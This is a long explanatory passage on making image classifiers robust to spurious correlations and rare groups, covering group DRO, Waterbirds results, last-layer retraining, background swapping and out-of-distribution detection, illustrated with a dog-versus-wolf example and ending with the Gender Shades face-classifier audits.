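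Training to minimize the largest group loss requires a group label for every training photograph. If a group contains many wrong labels, its loss may stay the highest throughout training, and the model may do worse on the other groups because training keeps focusing on that one. If a large network fits every training photograph, every group's loss is close to zero, so early stopping or a strong penalty on the parameters matters here too.

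Group DRO can also fail to protect groups that the engineer didn't list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any set of two or more groups has at least one that group DRO does not protect if the engineer leaves it out. Either standard training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than standard training would. Many omitted groups may come to no harm, but an engineer who lists Pulis and forgets dingoes could get a model that accepts more Pulis by rejecting more dingoes.

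### The Waterbirds benchmark

Researchers usually compare retraining methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It has 4,795 training images in four groups, the smallest of which has 56 images.

| Group | Training images | Weight that would make the groups equal |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |
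| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images. The dataset also includes a validation set of 1,199 images, for choosing a method's settings, and a test set of 5,794. In both, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. An engineer whose dog photographs all come from one biased source has no such balanced set, which matters when she interprets the results.

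### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained in the standard way on Waterbirds often has features that describe the bird, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Deep feature reweighting therefore leaves the earlier layers alone and fits a new last layer h on held-out data, with equal weight for each group:

(1/G) × Σ_g (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(h(φ(x)), y) + γ‖h‖²

G is the number of groups, n_g is the number of held-out images in group g, and φ(x) stands for the features the frozen layers produce. The last term penalises large parameters. Only the held-out images need group labels, and fitting a single layer takes little computing time.

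The method can't use features that the earlier layers never learned, as in Santurkar's experiment with unseen animals. Yang and colleagues measured this by balancing the training of the earlier layers and of the last layer separately. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed compared with standard training, averaged over datasets with each type of shift.

| Part of the network | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
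|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

If a classifier relies on snow, or predicts "dog" too often because wolves are scarce in the sample, training a new last layer can correct much of the problem. If a coat is rare in the sample, the network seems to need better features, and balancing helps only slightly. If an attribute is missing from the sample, neither kind of balancing helps.

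### Inferring the groups from mistakes

Group labels are expensive, so several methods are designed to work without them. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on snow, its mistakes should include many dogs in snow and wolves on grass. Automatic feature reweighting, from 2023, similarly retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that have a high loss.

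The first model's mistakes also include mislabelled and difficult photographs, so these get extra weight too. Neural classification trees have the same weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues give an example from GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, where the groups depend on age and sex. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Without group labels to choose their settings, Just Train Twice reached 67.2% and automatic feature reweighting 52.7%. The first model probably didn't rely on a strong shortcut, so the extra weight went to patients who were hard to classify for other reasons.

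Gourabathina and colleagues limit the damage by restricting what retraining can change. Their method weights each example by e^(γ(1−p)), where p is the probability the first model gave the correct label. It then finds the few directions in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with this method, compared with 82.0% when they retrained the whole last layer.

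Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, compare each example's features with the average features of the two classes:

margin = cos(φ(x), average of its own class) − cos(φ(x), average of the other class)

The half of the examples with the lowest margins forms one artificial group, and the other half forms a second. Training penalises differences in loss between the two groups. Under ideal conditions, the low-margin half contains every bird on an unusual background. Even then, those birds make up only 10% of that half, compared with 5% of the whole Waterbirds training set, so the artificial groups are still far from the real ones.

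The method then fits a new last layer on validation images with group labels, and this step seems to account for most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues compared margins from the network they were training with margins from a separate, fixed network. Before the new last layer was fitted, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the network's own margins and 69.0% with the fixed network's margins. Afterwards, it was 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively.

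Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use several networks to search for the groups. Each network marks examples whose features are closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. In the features of the classifier it is correcting, the method then shrinks the differences between marked and unmarked examples. It identifies which examples this change moves back to their own class after the original features had misplaced them. These examples make up half of each batch when the method retrains the last layer.

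Li and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare. The task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 89.1%. When they replaced the marks from the six additional networks with random ones, worst-group accuracy was 75.3%, so the networks' marks contained useful information.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Each of these methods has settings, such as how long to train the first model or how much weight to give its mistakes. Researchers may say that a method needs no group labels because it doesn't use them in training. But they may still try many settings and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

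This hidden use of labels makes a large difference for Just Train Twice. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% when group labels are used to choose its settings. Without them, its accuracy is 71.2%, only slightly above the 69.1% that Gourabathina and colleagues report for standard training. Their own method drops only from 90.7% to 90.1%.

The papers also disagree about which results used group labels. Two of them report a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% for a method called Correct-n-Contrast. Li and colleagues list it as using no group labels, while Gourabathina and colleagues list it as using them for tuning, as do Wang and colleagues. For another method, Evidential Alignment, Li and colleagues give 92.2% without group labels, but Gourabathina and colleagues got 78.9% when they ran it themselves. Both teams were comparing it with a method of their own, and it would take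 an independent rerun to tell which figure is closer to what an engineer could expect.

Yang and colleagues suggest a partial substitute for group labels, which is to keep the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. This needs only the ordinary labels. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best available choice with this method, compared with 15.0 points below when the model was chosen by overall accuracy.

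On Waterbirds, the balanced validation set makes this substitute look better than it would be for many engineers. A classifier that relies only on background gets about half the waterbirds in that set wrong, so its low worst-class accuracy reveals the problem. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, the classifier would get 95% of each class right and look excellent. Li and colleagues also fit their new last layer on the validation images, so they benefit from the balance twice. Their result on CelebA is better evidence for an engineer whose data source is biased, because blond men are about as rare in its validation set as in its training set.

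Worst-class accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare breeds. If a classifier accepts 98% of common-breed dogs and 60% of rare-breed dogs, and rare breeds are 5% of the validation dogs, its accuracy on the class "dog" is 96.1%. Raising the rare-breed rate to 98% would increase that accuracy by only 1.9 points, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise. She could measure performance on rare breeds much better with a few hundred photographs labeled by breed.

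### When a group is missing

Although no weighting can restore a missing group, an engineer can sometimes construct it from other groups. If she has dogs on grass and wolves in snow, she can cut out the dogs and paste them onto the snow. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate this:

1. Mark the animal on a coarse grid in a few hundred photographs.
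2. Train a small network on these to find the animal in all the others.
3. Cut out each animal and fill the hole in the background with a generative model.
4. During training, paste each animal onto a randomly chosen background.

The Waterbirds experiment used 287 marked images and no group labels. Every method was trained once on the full training set and once without the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds.

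| Method | Worst-group accuracy, full set | Without the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automated background swapping | Over 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data contained no images from the rare groups, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than standard training. Background swapping lost almost no accuracy, because it created images for both missing groups. Ordinary image alterations (blending images together, pasting patches between them and changing their colours) lowered the accuracy of standard training from 33.4% to 15.9%.

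The quality of the new background has a fairly small effect. Filling the hole with the average colour of the image lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the animal was far worse, because it leaves pieces of the bird in the background. These pieces then appear in pictures of the other class, and the classifier learns that a wing or a tail does not help predict the label.

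The same method had mixed results on Spawrious, the collection of generated dogs. It raised worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 81.4% on the hard one-to-one set and from 51.3% to 64.3% on the hard many-to-many set. CLIP, which Roder and Schweighofer did not train on Spawrious, scored 79.6% and 79.9% on these two sets. They attribute this to the many dog pictures in its pretraining data. Someone building a dog classifier might do well to start from CLIP, but it scored 31.5% on Waterbirds, so its results on dogs don't predict how it will do on other subjects.

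A combination missing from the training data can also be easier to handle if another class appears on both backgrounds. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to group DRO. One penalises the last layer for using features that differ between backgrounds within a class, and the other rewards it for using features that differ between classes on the same background. In a test with coloured digits, one class appeared in a single colour in training and the other in both. Worst-group accuracy was 16.3% with resampling, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with the added terms. Similarly, a network trained on wolves both in snow and on grass could learn what snow looks like, which would help it classify dogs in snow even if it had seen dogs only on grass.

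These methods depend on the sample already containing the necessary animals and backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds can put a Labrador in snow, but it can't produce a Dogo Argentino or a wolf from photographs of other animals. An engineer could use an image generator to make wolves, but if every wolf in the sample were generated and every dog photographed, the classifier might learn to detect traces of the generator, just as it might learn to detect zoo fences. Background swapping also leaves a grey coat unchanged, as do the edits used to diagnose a cue.

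### Results on Waterbirds since 2020

Li and colleagues collected the older figures below from publications or reproduced them. The newer figures come from the teams that proposed each method.

| Method | Year | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | | None | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 2020 | Training and validation | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 2021 | Validation, for settings | 86.7% |
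| Last-layer retraining | 2023 | Validation, for fitting | 92.9% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 2023 | Validation, for settings | 90.4% |
| Park and colleagues | 2025 | Training | 91.2% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 2026 | None | 90.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Validation, for fitting and settings | 93.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | None | 93.1% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 2026 | None, but 287 marked images | Over 92% |

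The highest score has risen by less than two points since 2020. The smaller groups in the test set have 642 images each, so a score of 93% has a margin of error of about two points, and the top methods are practically tied. The need for group labels has changed more. Group DRO required a group label for every training image, while two of the methods from 2026 come close to its score or exceed it without any group labels.

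How researchers choose settings can matter more than the method. Group DRO scores 91.4% in this table, 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment, where they chose settings by overall accuracy, and 73.1% in a comparison by Yang and colleagues without group labels. Waterbirds is also an easy case in some respects, with two classes, one known cue and pasted-in backgrounds.

### Twenty methods on twelve collections

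Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods, testing 20 algorithms on 12 datasets that include images, text and medical data. For each algorithm, they tried 16 combinations of settings and repeated the best combination three times, training over 10,000 models in all. Their main test used no group labels, so methods such as group DRO had to treat each class as a group.

Six of the collections have only one of the four types of shift, so they are the easiest to interpret. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except for the last two, which are worst-class accuracies.

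| Collection | Type of shift | Standard training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| Clinical notes | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Pairs of sentences | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Objects on changed backgrounds | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 78.2% |
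| Living-17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 33.1% |

Picking the best of many alternatives after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, so the smallest gains probably mean nothing. When several types of shift occurred together, the gains were sometimes much larger. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. Last-layer retraining was the best method on both, and it also had the highest average over all 12 collections, at 66.2% compared with 59.9% for standard training. Just Train Twice averaged 60.1%, and Learning from Failure averaged only 52.9%.

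Retraining a dog classifier is worth trying if it misclassifies huskies in snow or if its training data has too few wolves. Retraining is unlikely to help much with a coat that appears in only a handful of photographs. If a breed or look-alike is missing altogether, the engineer should spend her time finding photographs of it.

### Catching more wolves and mislabelling more dogs

Worst-group accuracy doesn't count the other animals that a classifier wrongly puts in a group's class. Yang and colleagues found that, in representative collections, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class.

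In an invented example, a classifier labels photographs of 950 dogs and 50 wolves, and an engineer then retrains it with more weight on wolves.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 931 (98%) | 874 (92%) |
| Wolves labelled "wolf" | 30 (60%) | 45 (90%) |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision for "wolf" | 30 of 49 (61%) | 45 of 121 (37%) |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 91.9% |

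Dogs are so numerous that a small rise in their error rate adds more errors than a large improvement on wolves removes. The retrained classifier finds 15 more wolves but mislabels 57 more dogs as wolves, or 3.8 false alarms for each additional wolf. A sheep farmer would probably accept that, since a missed wolf can do far more harm than a few needless trips to the field, but someone who uses the camera to decide which animals to shoot should not. Conversely, a classifier retrained to accept more huskies may also accept more wolves.

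The trade-off that Yang and colleagues call fundamental is a correlation they measured between models, and it need not hold for every change. Retraining that only shifts the balance between two classes reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but better features can reduce both. When Roder and Schweighofer swapped backgrounds to make up for the missing Waterbirds groups, worst-group accuracy rose, and overall accuracy rose from 68.4% to 95.1%, which exchanging one error for the other could hardly have achieved. The main results for the methods from 2025 and 2026 include worst-group accuracy, and mostly average accuracy too, but not precision. An engineer who adopts one of these methods should therefore check how many of the animals the classifier labels "wolf" are dogs before relying on it.

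## Letting the classifier decline unfamiliar animals

An engineer can't collect examples of every animal that someone might mistake for a dog, and new ones may appear after release. To limit the resulting errors, the classifier can abstain, which means declining to label a photograph that looks too unlike the training data and referring it to a person or another process. A detector gives each photograph a familiarity score and refers those that score below a threshold. Researchers call the inputs it should catch outliers, or "out-of-distribution" inputs.

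### Four ways to score familiarity

The simplest score is the probability of the most likely class:

S(x) = max_c P(c | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%, so the probability can't be taken literally. Confidence was still somewhat higher for real digits. The AUC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

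Energy uses the raw scores z_c before softmax turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_c)

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. In the earlier example, raw scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −3 for "dog", "cat" and "car" gave the same probabilities as scores 5 points lower, but the higher scores have an energy of −2.27 and the lower ones 2.73. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two real pictures, one familiar and one unfamiliar, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

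Other scores measure distance in the network's features, φ(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training photographs spread around their class averages. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A photograph that differs from the "dog" average by 2 units on the first feature alone has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 2 units on the second alone has a distance of 16.

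This assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average, which may suit dogs badly if pugs and greyhounds form separate clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training photograph:

r_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u_(k)‖, where u(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With that setting, a new photograph of a breed that has only ten training photographs might count as distant even though the network has seen the breed, because at least 40 of its 50 nearest neighbours must show other breeds.

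Sun and colleagues compared all four scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of outliers each score accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures. This measure is called FPR95, and lower is better.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Scenes | Average of five outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 59.7% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
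| Energy | 54.4% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four scores on house numbers and the worst on scenes, so a score's average performance across outlier sets is weak evidence of how well it will work on wolves.

### How a wolf gets a confident "dog"

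All four scores depend on what the network learned to separate its known classes. The highest probability only compares those classes with one another, because softmax makes their probabilities sum to one. Energy also reflects how high the raw scores are, but a wolf's muzzle, legs and tail can raise the raw score for "dog" as much as a dog's do. The distances fail if the network never learned a feature that separates wolves from dogs. In the earlier model, which used only a muzzle and an ear measurement, the husky and the wolf had identical measurements, so all four scores would be identical too.

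Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as outliers. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs and cats largely overlapped.

They also found the opposite error. Photographs that show several objects often make a network unsure which label to choose, even when they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used the network's uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from outliers, the AUC was only about 0.6. Such a detector might decline to classify a picture of a dog beside a cat but accept a lone wolf.

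### Training with added outliers

An engineer can also train the network to be unsure about outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the loss:

mean over known pictures of −ln P(y | x) + λ × mean over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_c ln P(c | x′)

K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability for every class. For the raw scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −3, the term is 2.44, compared with a minimum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities.

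For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from a huge collection of web pictures, excluding any that were also in CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training on these outliers reduced false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% of familiar pictures when the detector catches 95% of outliers. This measure is the reverse of the one in the table above. The test outliers came from other collections, so the network had learned something more general than how to recognise its training outliers. Pictures distorted with noise did not work as training outliers, because the network memorised the noise.

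Liu and colleagues instead train the network to give known pictures low energy and outliers high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training sample from the chosen outliers. The outliers then act much like counterexamples, and the choice of outliers matters for the same reason that the choice of counterexamples does.

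In a related experiment, Li and colleagues show how much the choice of outliers matters when a network has a separate class for them. Their network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A dog classifier trained with furniture as outliers would likewise probably fail to recognise wolves as outliers.

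Training with outliers can also increase false rejections. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A web collection used as outliers may contain dogs. If it includes Dogo Argentinos and the sample doesn't, the network will learn to give that breed low confidence.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold without using outliers. They score photographs kept out of training and set the threshold so that 95% of these photographs pass. With 1,000 photographs, the threshold falls just above the 50 lowest scores. *CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, sets its threshold this way. Its score measures how well the main patterns in the training data can reproduce an image's features. A perfect reproduction scores 1, and the threshold is 0.9426.

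The 95% holds only for photographs like those used to set the threshold. If those show only common breeds, the detector may refer far more than 5% of rare-breed dogs. The procedure also doesn't limit how many wolves pass, because it uses no photographs of wolves. To measure that, the engineer needs some labelled wolf photographs. A few dozen can give a rough estimate, even if they are too few for training.

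### Close and distant outliers

Detectors do much worse on outliers that resemble the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports the following results for a method based on a vision-language model. Each percentage is the share of outliers the method accepts when it also accepts 95% of pictures of the known classes.

| Known classes | Close outliers | Accepted | AUC | Distant outliers | Accepted | AUC |
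|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | NINCO | 60.9% | 0.842 | Textures | 18.2% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 0.842 | Handwritten digits | 0.01% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | 0.918 | Handwritten digits | 0.00% | 1.000 |

NINCO is a hand-checked set of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but it has a "wolf" class and CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class. The last row therefore includes the wolf-and-dog problem, though it doesn't give a separate figure for wolves. Wolves are among ImageNet's known classes, so the ImageNet test cannot show whether a detector would catch them as outliers.

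Part of the gap on ImageNet is circular because, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains, the standard benchmark divides ImageNet's outlier sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. The CIFAR comparison is better evidence because it divides the sets by what the pictures show. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measured distances between collections with CLIP and also found CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 near each other and textures far from both.

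Other recent results are also discouraging. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found that detectors using probability or energy scores accepted over 60% of outliers on average. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both known pictures and outliers, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, its AUC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set.

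A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar animals. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. No detector was best for every version, so an engineer has to test detectors on her own classifier, using look-alikes from the place where it will run.

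### Rare breeds are unfamiliar too

A familiarity score measures how much an animal resembles the training photographs, not whether it is a dog. If those photographs include no Pulis or wolves, a Puli and a wolf can get the same score, and no threshold will then separate them. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) distinguishes irrelevant inputs, new classes, and known classes whose appearance has changed. The wolf belongs to a new class and the Puli to a known one, but the detector measures only how unfamiliar each looks.

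What counts as a new class depends on the rule the classifier has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could count either as a new class or as an unfamiliar kind of animal.

They also found that modern detectors respond more strongly to changes in how known classes look than to new classes. Zooming in on an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer but lowered the picture's familiarity rank by almost 40% on two detectors. If this holds for dogs, an oddly photographed Labrador may be more likely to be referred than a wolf in an ordinary pose. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers left all living things out of their set of new classes to avoid ambiguous labels.

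Classes with few training photographs have a similar problem. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes detectors that treat pictures of rare classes as outliers while the classifier puts real outliers into common classes. *MARVEL* (2026), a paper on medical images, attributes this partly to confusing scarce data with real unfamiliarity. A breed with no training photographs is even harder to handle.

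Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a known class that looks different. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some think the classifier should learn to handle every such change, while others would refer an input to a person whenever the classifier's answer is unreliable. The second aim suits a dog classifier better, since referring a Puli that it already gets right wastes a person's time. *TrustLoRA* (2025) calls this aim failure detection, which means accepting only correct answers. But Yang and colleagues report that, in the studies they reviewed, no modern detector did this better than the highest class probability.

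### What 115 referrals buy

The earlier example had 1,000 photographs and 92 errors. Suppose a detector refers 5% of the common-breed dogs, 50% of the rare-breed dogs and 60% of the wolves. These rates are invented, and the 150 other animals are left out. The last column assumes that, within each group, the detector is equally likely to refer photographs the classifier gets right and ones it gets wrong.

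| Group | Photographs | Referred | Errors among those referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs of common breeds | 700 | 35 | 1 |
| Dogs of rare breeds | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Wolves | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| Total | 850 | 115 | 42 |

Of the 115 referrals, 85 are dogs and 30 are wolves. A person who labels them all correctly fixes about 42 errors, roughly half of them wolves that the classifier had accepted as dogs. The classifier still accepts another 14 wolves as dogs, and no one reviews them. The gain on wolves may be smaller in practice, since a detector is probably less likely to refer the wolves that look most like dogs.

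If false rejections and false acceptances are equally harmful, the referrals are worthwhile when an error is more than about 2.7 times as burdensome as a review (115/42). If only accepted wolves matter, each must be more than about 5.5 times as burdensome (115/21). A sheep farmer would readily do that many reviews to avoid accepting one wolf, because each takes only seconds. In an app that sorts family photographs, correcting an error takes the user about as much effort as a review, so the app can guess instead of referring.

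When wolves are rare, catching each one takes more reviews. With 5 wolves instead of 50, the detector refers 88 photographs and catches about two of the wolves the classifier accepts, which is more than 40 reviews per wolf caught. Review can also become impractical when there are many photographs. At the original rates, a million photographs would produce 115,000 referrals, which would take about 640 hours to review at 20 seconds each.

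Someone who can tell a wolf from a husky has to be available to check the referred animals. If the system instead rejected all of them, it would exclude 21 more wolves but also reject about 64 dogs it had classified correctly.

The engineer can change the threshold, but each further wolf costs more reviews. The first and last rows below use further invented rates.

| Common breeds referred | Rare breeds referred | Wolves referred | Total referrals | Wolves still accepted |
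|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (1%) | 25 (25%) | 20 (40%) | 52 | 21 |
| 35 (5%) | 50 (50%) | 30 (60%) | 115 | 14 |
| 140 (20%) | 80 (80%) | 45 (90%) | 265 | 3 or 4 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 9 referrals for each additional wolf caught, and moving from the second to the third adds about 14. Adding photographs of rare breeds to the training data would improve this trade-off more than any threshold could, because the detector would then refer fewer dogs.

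### Learning from the referrals

Referred photographs are good training examples because they show animals that the sample lacked. If there are too many to label, the engineer can group them by their features and label a few from each group, so that she doesn't end up labelling 200 pictures of one malamute. She should add both the rare breeds, labelled "dog", and the wolves, labelled "not dog". If she added only the wolves, the classifier might learn to reject unfamiliar animals in general, and so reject more dogs of rare breeds.

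Lee and colleagues describe a quick way to add a class without retraining the network. The engineer computes the average features of the new wolves and updates the shared covariance matrix:

Σ_new = C/(C+1) × Σ + 1/(C+1) × Σ_wolf

where C is the number of existing classes and Σ_wolf is the covariance of the wolves' features. The classifier then assigns each animal to the class with the nearest average. Like retraining only the last layer, this works only if the existing features already separate wolves from dogs.

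Labelling only the referrals biases the next sample in a new way. Wolves are 6% of the 850 photographs in the example but 26% of the referrals, while common-breed dogs fall from 82% to 30%. A classifier trained on the referrals alone would greatly overestimate how common wolves are. Weighting each group by its share of the photographs encountered in use corrects the proportions, but the sample still lacks the wolves that the detector classed as familiar. These include the 14 that the classifier accepted as dogs, which are the examples most needed for training. Tests that use only referred photographs are also distorted, as in the earlier case where a classifier chose the test cases.

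As in that case, the remedy is to label a random share of the photographs that the detector did not refer. Suppose the engineer receives 20 times as many photographs as in the example and labels all 2,300 referrals and a random 5% of the other 14,700. Those 735 photographs should include about 20 wolves, 14 of which the classifier had accepted. In estimates and in training, she can count each randomly chosen photograph 20 times and each referral once, which restores the original proportions. She should keep some referrals and some randomly chosen photographs out of training for the next test, and reset the threshold after retraining, which changes the features and scores.

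Tracking the referral rate also helps. A jump from 5% to 12% may be caused by a new camera, the first snow or an unfamiliar animal, and someone has to look at the photographs to find out which. A steady rate is only weak evidence that no new animals have appeared. If jackals arrive and the detector scores them as familiar as dogs, the rate will barely change, and only the random checks will reveal them.

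## When the misclassified are people

The dog classifier's two errors also occur in systems that classify people. A program that looks for skin cancer can miss a tumour because it is on dark skin, and a face-matching system can accept a stranger as the person the police want. An unrepresentative training sample is often at least partly responsible. But poor photographs, wrong labels and a badly chosen cut-off can produce similar error rates, and in those cases adding more photographs of the affected group may not help much.

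### Three commercial gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial programs that labelled faces "male" or "female". They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker". The table shows the share of each group that the programs got wrong in spring 2017.

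| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Because the program has only two possible answers, labeling a woman "male" is both a false rejection from the female class and a false acceptance into the male class. (The paper describes its error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of each label's uses that were wrong, but its totals add up only if the rates are the share of people in each group who were mislabeled.) Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors.

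The portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so image quality could have caused the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones and included both darker and lighter faces. The programs still misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker women, and at most 5.7% of any other group. Only about 27 of these portraits showed lighter women, so even if a program classified all of them correctly, its true error rate for lighter women could still be 10%, but the gap is too wide for chance or resolution to explain.

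### How much of this was sampling

The companies' documentation did not mention training data, so the audit could not show what the programs had learned from. Buolamwini and Gebru's counts are for two public benchmarks, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A company that tested its program on either benchmark would have had little warning of the problem, but the counts are only indirect evidence about its training data. Later accounts sometimes miss this, as when *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes the data used to train these classifiers as overwhelmingly lighter-skinned.

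Skin colour alone doesn't explain the results well either, since Face++ did better on darker men than on lighter women. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) altered only the skin tone in photographs of faces and found little effect on the classifications. Cropping out the hair did not remove the gap between groups. The researchers suspected that differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks were responsible. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites another study in which skin type had a minimal effect, and describes the causes as poorly understood.

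These experiments do not rule out the training sample as a cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and a collection with few darker-skinned women would lack those features too. An engineer who balanced only the skin tones could still leave out features the program needed to learn.

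The companies' later releases are further evidence that they could reduce the gap. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, but it had also changed the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

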